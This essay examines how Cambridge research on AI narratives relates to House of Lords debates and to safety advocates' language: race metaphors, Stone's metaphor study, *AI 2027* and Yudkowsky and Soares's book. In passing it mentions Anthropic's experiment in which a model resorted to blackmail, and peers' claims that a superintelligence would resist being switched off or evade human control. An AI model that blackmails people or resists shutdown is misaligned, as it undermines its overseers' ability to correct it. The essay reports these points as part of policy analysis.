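- **Offering other points of view:** In Forster's story, a mother is content with the Machine and her son is not. The officials could ask which patients and staff would dislike the new system, and why.
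- **Creating and holding together a group:** People who have been through something together often tell the same story about it. Nurses who remember an earlier computer system failing may be one such group, and the officials would need to know this before asking them to trust another.
- **Serving as a model:** A story can be a simplified version of a real system, a little like an economist's model. Forster's characters rely on the Machine, forget how to repair it and die when it fails. The officials could check each step against the hospital, starting with who would still know how to assign beds by hand after ten years.
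- **Helping people to anticipate:** The Machine gets worse gradually, and people get used to its faults. The officials might therefore plan for a slow decline as well as a sudden breakdown.

These are good questions, and the officials might not think of them from looking at a spreadsheet. But they can't learn from Forster how likely any of this is. To estimate that, they would need records from hospitals that have used similar systems.

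The choice of story also matters. An official who already likes the system could pick one of Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent machines run everything well, and come away with more comfortable questions. People can cherry-pick statistics too, but statisticians have agreed ways of checking whether a sample is representative. Reading several stories that disagree would help.

Researchers could test the method by giving two groups of officials the same plan to review, asking one group to read and discuss some stories first, and then comparing the problems each group foresaw with those that later occurred. The profile describes what decision-makers could gain from listening to stories, but it doesn't give an example of a government department that has tried it. Craig's old job makes officials more likely to at least hear about the idea.

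### Films in the House of Lords

Politicians had been talking about stories without help from this research. In May 2022 the Lords debated a follow-up to the 2018 committee's report. According to Parliament's official record (Hansard, 2022), Lord Holmes, a member of the original committee, complained that the "narrative" about AI could become negative and fearful: "the bots are coming, our jobs are going". He wanted much more public debate, modelled on the inquiry into IVF that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. He contrasted that inquiry with the handling of GM foods, on which he thought nobody had engaged the public.

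Holmes sounds a lot like the Cambridge team, which had also used the example of GM crops and called for public dialogue. But he was not one of the six committee members who went to Cambridge, and the committee had heard the GM comparison from other witnesses. The word "narrative" was also common in politics by then.

The dialogue seems to have made little progress. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2018 committee, told the Lords in January 2026 that the committee had recommended Warnock's approach, but "sadly it has not been followed" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

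On 22 March 2024 the Lords debated Holmes's bill to create a single authority for AI. Lynch (2024) reported on the debate for the *Independent* in *Hollywood has 'helped to fan flames of fear about AI', peers hear*. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that films had long planted "seeds of fear and fascination" in people of his generation. He mentioned HAL 9000 and a "hellish future" in which Skynet from the *Terminator* films takes over the world.

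Ranger was talking about the influence of films, not using them to predict what AI would do, so this is not proof that the research had changed nothing. He said films had "helped fan the flames" for engineers and "super-geeks", and that many of them had gone on to found the biggest technology companies. The words "of fear" in the headline are not in that sentence. His point is close to Dillon's argument that fiction influences the people who build AI, although he had no more evidence for it than the project did.

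Ranger didn't ask for tougher rules to stop Skynet either. He supported the bill's aims but doubted that one authority could regulate AI, and he thought the industry needed room to innovate. According to Hansard, he opened his speech by comparing AI with steam and electricity. Other peers quoted by Lynch talked about paying artists whose work companies use to train AI, and about images of child abuse in training data. These are the kinds of present-day problems the Cambridge team wanted politicians to discuss.

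A better example of a peer arguing from a film comes from a debate on 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Lord Fairfax, who believes that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, said that such a system wouldn't let people pull the plug. He then recommended *Ex Machina*, a "wonderful film about all this", in which the AI does not allow it. He also traced his lifelong interest in the subject to a book, *The Silicon Idol*, which led him to speak about it in the Lords in his twenties. This supports the project's suggestion that stories can influence policymakers directly, without first changing public opinion. But people aren't always right about what influenced them, and he is only one peer.

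Fairfax based most of his case on other sources, including a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that may evade human control, and the 2023 statement by scientists and company heads on AI and extinction. Baroness Kidron made an argument much like Hermann's about the people behind the technology. "AI will not evade human control because it suddenly becomes clever," she said, but because people have designed systems in which nobody is responsible.

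In the same debate, Lord Goldsmith cited Anthropic's blackmail experiment as a glimpse of what losing control looks like. If the company's researchers are right that the model learned this behaviour from science fiction, then fiction influenced the House of Lords debate in a way the Cambridge team hadn't thought of. It shaped the model's behaviour, which Goldsmith could then cite as evidence whether or not he had ever seen a film about robots.

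### From "mundane" risks to superintelligence

The view that the important risks are mundane persisted in the Lords for some years. In February 2024 Baroness Stowell, who chaired another Lords committee, presented its report on large language models. According to Silicon UK's *Lords*, she warned the government not to miss opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks". The Cambridge team had described human-like AI in similar terms in 2018.

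Two years later the government was talking very differently. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt asked about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Like Fairfax, he thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, had examined more than 30 of them (Hansard). She said one of its priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control, and that it was supporting research on the problem through a £15 million fund. Five days later a government whip, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026).

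If the project had persuaded politicians that superintelligence was a distraction, they had changed their minds by January 2026. The peers who were most worried that month mostly quoted scientists, company heads and MI5, and AI had become far more capable since 2018. These are more likely reasons for the change than films or research about films.

Baroness Lloyd talked about models, capabilities and tests rather than robots, which fits the project's advice on embodiment. But this is weak evidence of the project's influence, because by 2026 millions of people in Britain had used a chatbot, and a minister could be expected to know that AI is software without a report from Cambridge.

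Regulation changed less than the way politicians talked about risk. In 2018 the Lords committee thought that AI-specific laws were "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd said that existing regulators still handled most uses of AI, and she would not speculate about new legislation. The government had set up an institute and paid for research, so the new worries had some effect. But official perceptions in Britain changed a great deal while the basic approach to regulation stayed much the same, which fits poorly with the Templeton foundation's claim that perceptions largely determine regulation.

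## How AI safety advocates talk about risk, and whether the research changed it

ControlAI, one of many groups of AI safety advocates, helped some of the peers who warned about superintelligence in January 2026. AI safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. The Cambridge research was relevant to them because newspapers often illustrated their warnings with the killer robots it criticised. Many advocates now describe the danger as software with the wrong goals rather than an army of robots, as the Cambridge team would have liked. But leading advocates were already doing so before the project began.

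### Hawking, *Transcendence* and the Terminator

The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, is a good example. It opens with the film, which was then in cinemas. The scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, though tempting, could be "our worst mistake in history". They listed things that advanced AI might do without a body, such as outsmarting financial markets and manipulating leaders. They also warned that a sudden leap in AI might happen differently from the one in the film.

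They also told a short story of their own. If aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, people probably wouldn't just reply, "OK, call us when you get here". The scientists thought this was more or less how people were treating AI. The Royal Society's 2018 report recommended the technique their article had used, which was to start with a famous film and then correct it. The Cambridge team knew the article and quoted from it.

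Some readers thought of the Terminator even though the scientists hadn't mentioned Skynet. In April 2014, Wei shared an earlier version of the text with a blog's readers in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

Much the same happened in January 2015 to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter called for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter and its research plan "remarkably even-handed" and attacked CNET and the BBC for their alarming headlines. The World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015) contrasted the letter's practical research questions with Hollywood's dystopias, including *The Terminator*.

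Not every advocate avoided Terminator imagery. According to *Elon Musk and scientists agree*, Elon Musk had expressed fears of a Terminator-style future before he signed the letter.

The Future of Life Institute also responded to this kind of coverage in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which makes fun of articles that pair a warning from Hawking with a picture of an armed robot. It argues that these articles combine three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. A driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. A machine can harm people without hating them, just as the builders of a hydroelectric dam can flood an anthill without hating ants. A superintelligent system would need only an internet connection to cause harm, because it could pay or manipulate people to act for it.

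This is close to the Cambridge team's complaint about embodiment. The page has no date, and its reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference, so the current version may be no older than the project. But its list of things a superintelligent AI could do is older, since the institute took it almost word for word from the 2014 article. Yudkowsky had already complained in 2007 about people who responded to his arguments by bringing up *The Terminator*.

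The personal links also make it hard to credit the Cambridge project with this way of speaking. When the article came out, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) (Faculty of Philosophy, University of Cambridge, 2014). Russell also advised the Future of Life Institute and helped to start its open letter (*AI FAQ*, Future of Life Institute, 2015). He had been making this argument in public for three years by the time he spoke at the project's third workshop in July 2017, so the Cambridge team could have learned it from him.

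In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. Its open letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The warning is frightening but doesn't mention robots, which fits the 2018 report's advice on embodiment and the institute's earlier views equally well.

### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper on the "AI race"

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) has the most direct message for safety advocates of any of the Cambridge research. Written in November 2017, it examined the increasingly common metaphor of AI development as a race for advantage between companies or countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of CSER, and Cave was executive director of CFI.

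They considered the risks of an actual race and the risks of talking about one. The dangers they named were that competitors would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely.

Talk of an AI race can help start one. Suppose American officials hear that China is racing to build powerful AI. They spend more on AI and drop rules that might slow it down. Chinese officials conclude that the United States is racing and do the same. Each side now has evidence that the other is racing, though neither was at the start.

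Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore discussed what researchers could do, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. But they said the language of a race also reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Safety researchers already knew that a race could be dangerous. An earlier paper, *Racing to the precipice*, had modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh added the question of language, which matters because the way people describe their competitors can affect how hostile they feel towards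 them.

The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award*, the sponsor was the Partnership on AI, an organisation of the world's leading AI companies. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the paper, also took part in a workshop on avoiding an AI race, where safety advocates could discuss the problem with them in person. Jaan Tallinn attended too, representing both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote up the workshop for the company GoodAI.

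### How the race metaphor spread

The advice had little visible effect on American politics. Many of the following examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a 2026 paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote:

- **2018:** Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told US senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors.
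- **2021:** A national commission on AI and security warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans".
- **2024:** Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI".
- **2025:** The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan with the words "Winning the Race" on the cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes.
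- **2026:** President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The quotation appears in a paper by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

People have used the race metaphor to argue for very different policies. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, using it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace" China in innovation instead of adopting European-style rules. Lobbyists made a similar case for a moratorium on US state AI laws. According to a critique in Lawfare, AI development has no finish line, unlike a race, and a lead is hard to keep because others soon copy what the leader knows.

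There is a little evidence that the race metaphor has done the kind of harm Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. The plan's first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account of how race language in one country can weaken the case for caution in another.

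### Safety advocates on both sides

Industry had an obvious interest in the race story, but people concerned about AI safety also helped to spread it. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two research organisations that appear to have shaped President Biden's AI policy. Several people who worked on restricting China's access to advanced chips had overlapped at CSET or the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of CFI's original partners.

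In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a strategy in which allied democracies develop AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, so Amodei must have known the danger of going too fast.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. The article is more credible on this point because its author had a financial reason to leave the foundation out.

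These advocates may have had safety reasons for wanting to slow China down. In the *Racing to the precipice* model, fewer teams can mean less danger, which is an argument for keeping chips from a competitor. But hostility increases the danger, and export controls can make a competitor more hostile. Someone who accepts the model could support or oppose the controls, depending on which effect they think is larger. Changing the metaphor would affect only the hostility.

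CSET's own researchers warned in *Mainframes*, a study of competitive and cooperative language about AI, that the perception of an arms race could lead great powers to disregard investments in safety. So the people who worked on export controls could have read much the same warning from colleagues as from the Cambridge project.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work: a race with one side

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was a professor at CFI and was making a stronger claim. In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks). They argued that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the government mainly wanted to help the economy by getting businesses to use AI. They saw no sign of a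 huge state project to build AGI. They thought the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a long passage making the same argument, that the race story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the story a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling.

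The evidence supports the claim that the two countries have different priorities better than it supports the word "fiction". China's national plan for using AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government could change its priorities quickly or keep a project secret. American officials can also have good reasons to worry about Chinese AI in weapons or surveillance, even if the Chinese government has no interest in AGI.

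Rendall and his co-authors are more cautious, saying that China doesn't "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They think that in a race, a country could be overtaken by its rival, the competition could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of the winning AI. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to make AI safer, both alone and with other countries.

Rendall and colleagues also cite the 2026 paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote as evidence that a race "narrative" has taken hold in the United States. This clearly shows researchers on AI risk using work from CFI, but it is narrow evidence of influence. They are academics writing for other academics, and they cite the paper to support a statement about American politics, which doesn't show that it changed their own language. Their references also include a 2023 *Time* article by the safety researcher Katja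 Grace, titled "AI is not an arms race".

Cambridge has continued to argue against the metaphor. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) published a collection of essays against treating AI as a contest that one country must win. Contributors included the military historian Lawrence Freedman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The following month, the school asked why the arms race metaphor persists when AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. One reason it gave was the growing economic and political rivalry between countries. If that is right, politicians talk about a race partly because they already see the other country as a rival, so better metaphors will have only a limited effect.

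### Stone's study of metaphors

Daniel Stone, who had worked in Australian politics, studied the language of the wider AI debate in a year-long project with CFI. He presented the results at Girton College, Cambridge, in August 2024 (Stone 2024, *International AI Narratives Research*). He used a sample of 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US. Much of it came from parliamentary and congressional committee meetings, where companies, officials, academics and campaigners speak, and he added social media comments to represent the public.

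Stone sorted the metaphors into a scheme of 22 "narrative frames", which divide into 48 smaller ones. A frame here is a pattern of words that suggests who is responsible and what should be done. Four frames dominated:

- **Journey-Race:** Technology companies used this most. There is a prize worth winning, the race has already started, and rules exist to keep it fair. The public's role is to cheer for its champion.
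- **Journey:** Civil servants preferred this one, with phrases such as "on the right path" and "the next milestone". They seldom said where the journey was going, which makes it hard to tell whether they have made progress.
- **War:** Advocates and academics often used this frame, as did politicians and the public. Something precious is under attack, and everyone must help to defend it.
- **Building:** This was common among political leaders, and some advocates and academics used it too. People work together from a plan, and the result may collapse if they cut corners.

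Companies stuck to their frame, while advocates and academics mixed many frames. Stone's example is a well-known advocacy group that described social media as having tentacles and taking society hostage, then moved on to a creepy face hidden from view and to AI as a growing monster. Listeners can't easily tell from this mix what the problem is or who should solve it.

Stone thinks the war frame hurts the advocates' own cause the most. It needs an enemy and an idea of victory, and advocates rarely agree on either. Some blame Zuckerberg or large companies, but most people don't see them as evil enough to justify a war. Others blame AI itself, which seems less like an enemy once people have used it. Frightened listeners then settle on a foreign country, usually China, and an American company that promises to win the race sounds like the answer.

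Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* had made a related argument in 2023. It claimed that the idea of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating companies.

### How far to trust Stone's findings

The talk is persuasive, but it provides much less evidence than a paper would. Stone doesn't say how often each group used each frame, how many speakers there were, or whether a second person sorted the same passages with similar results. The talk's web page describes the method as peer-reviewed, but that doesn't mean reviewers checked this study. The page ends with an invitation for readers working on AI policy to get in touch for help with their messages, so Stone has a professional interest in the idea that advocates are choosing the wrong words.

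Sorting by metaphor can also hide what a speaker wants. Stone's main example of the race frame is Amodei's evidence to US senators. Amodei talked about companies racing to be first, but in the same passage he asked for regular testing and auditing and for "appropriate guard rails", which many safety advocates would agree with. Companies also use metaphors other than the race. In January 2025 the head of Scale AI, an AI company with military contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advert telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

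Stone infers from companies' consistent language that they chose their words deliberately. They may have, but their similar aims could also explain the consistency. "Advocates" covers people worried about copyright, privacy, discrimination and human extinction, and we should expect people with such different aims to use different metaphors.

The least certain step in Stone's argument is that war metaphors lead to fear of China. Stone's evidence is comments from the public, but people can blame China without having heard an advocate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors offer another explanation, which is that companies and officials had been telling Americans about a Chinese threat since 2017. To separate the two explanations, Stone would need to show that people who heard the advocates' war metaphors became more worried about China than people who didn't.

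### Testing words before using them

Researchers could do this with an experiment. They could describe the same proposal, such as compulsory tests for powerful models, to one randomly assigned group as a rule in a race, to another as a defence in a war and to a third as the foundations of a building. They would then ask people whether they support the proposal, whom they blame for the problem and how they feel about China.

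Stone relies instead on an experiment about crime. About 500 people read the same statistics in an article that described crime either as a beast preying on a city or as a virus infecting it. Those who read about the beast tended to want more police and prisons, while those who read about the virus were more likely to favour social reforms. Stone also says that choosing metaphors well has led to "double-digit improvements" in surveys, but gives no figures for a message about AI.

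Experiments on AI suggest that wording matters less than content. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, human-like wording had hardly any effect on opinions, but articles about catastrophic risks changed them. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also changed opinions. None of these studies compared race, war and building metaphors, but an advocate with limited time might do better to improve the evidence in an article than to remove its military language.

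Advocacy groups may well test their messages in private, as political campaigns do. Public polls are a poor substitute for those tests because they rarely show what persuaded people. For example, the many Americans who think AI is developing too fast could have got that idea from a campaign, a news report or a chatbot at work.

Stone's practical advice is still sensible, and an advocate can use it without accepting Stone's theory about China. One example in the talk, from the European Parliament, describes AI progress as a steady stream that surges forward and erodes boundaries, as if nobody were responsible for it. Stone suggests saying instead that the dam may break if governments don't shore up existing policies, which at least tells listeners who should act. This addresses Hermann's complaint that stories about AI hide the people behind it.

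### *AI 2027*

Two of the best-known warnings about AI in 2025 relied on storytelling. One was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about the arrival of superintelligent AI. It has two endings: in "Slowdown", safety measures lead to AI that greatly benefits people, and in "Race", superintelligent machines take over. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the scenario "speculative science fiction".

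The scenario includes much of what Stone found missing from advocates' language: who is making the decisions, what could go wrong and what a better outcome would look like. It also resembles Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning. Its characters keep developing more capable AI because "in their eyes" they will otherwise lose catastrophically to China, and the ending called "Race" is the one where everything goes wrong.

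But readers may remember the rivalry better than the warning. Someone could finish the story convinced that China is close behind and that the United States must hurry, which is the belief Ó hÉigeartaigh has been trying to correct. Researchers could test this by asking people about China and about slowing down AI before and after they read the story.

The 2018 report also drew a lesson from nuclear power, that a public conversation about a technology benefits from a range of credible scenarios that the main interested groups have agreed on. *AI 2027* only partly follows this advice, since it offers two endings from one group of authors. Each date or event added to a scenario also makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told.

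### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the other prominent warning of 2025, also follows some of the Cambridge advice but not the rest. Sable, the AI in its fictional section, is dangerous without having a robot soldier's body. The title identifies anyone who builds the technology as the cause of the disaster and implies that people shouldn't build it. By Stone's standards this message is clear, and it doesn't present AI development as a race that a champion could win.

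The 2018 report, though, recommended that communicators consider how confidently anyone can speak about each aspect of AI, and how to build the uncertainties into the story. A title that includes "everyone dies" conveys no uncertainty. Its authors may reply that they are confident and that a milder title would misrepresent their view. They might also point to climate change, where cautious scientific language left many people unconcerned about a real danger.

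Critics can overlook these differences too. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) says both works claim that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. This description omits the happy ending of *AI 2027* and the condition set by the "if" in the book's title.

El Louadi traces the reasoning in both works to Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion and Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, which both predate the AI Narratives project. There is no known citation of the Cambridge research in either work, although only a full check of their notes and sources could rule one out. The writers could also have learned of the research from colleagues without citing it. But Yudkowsky, at least, had been thinking about fiction's effect on arguments about AI for ten years before the project began.
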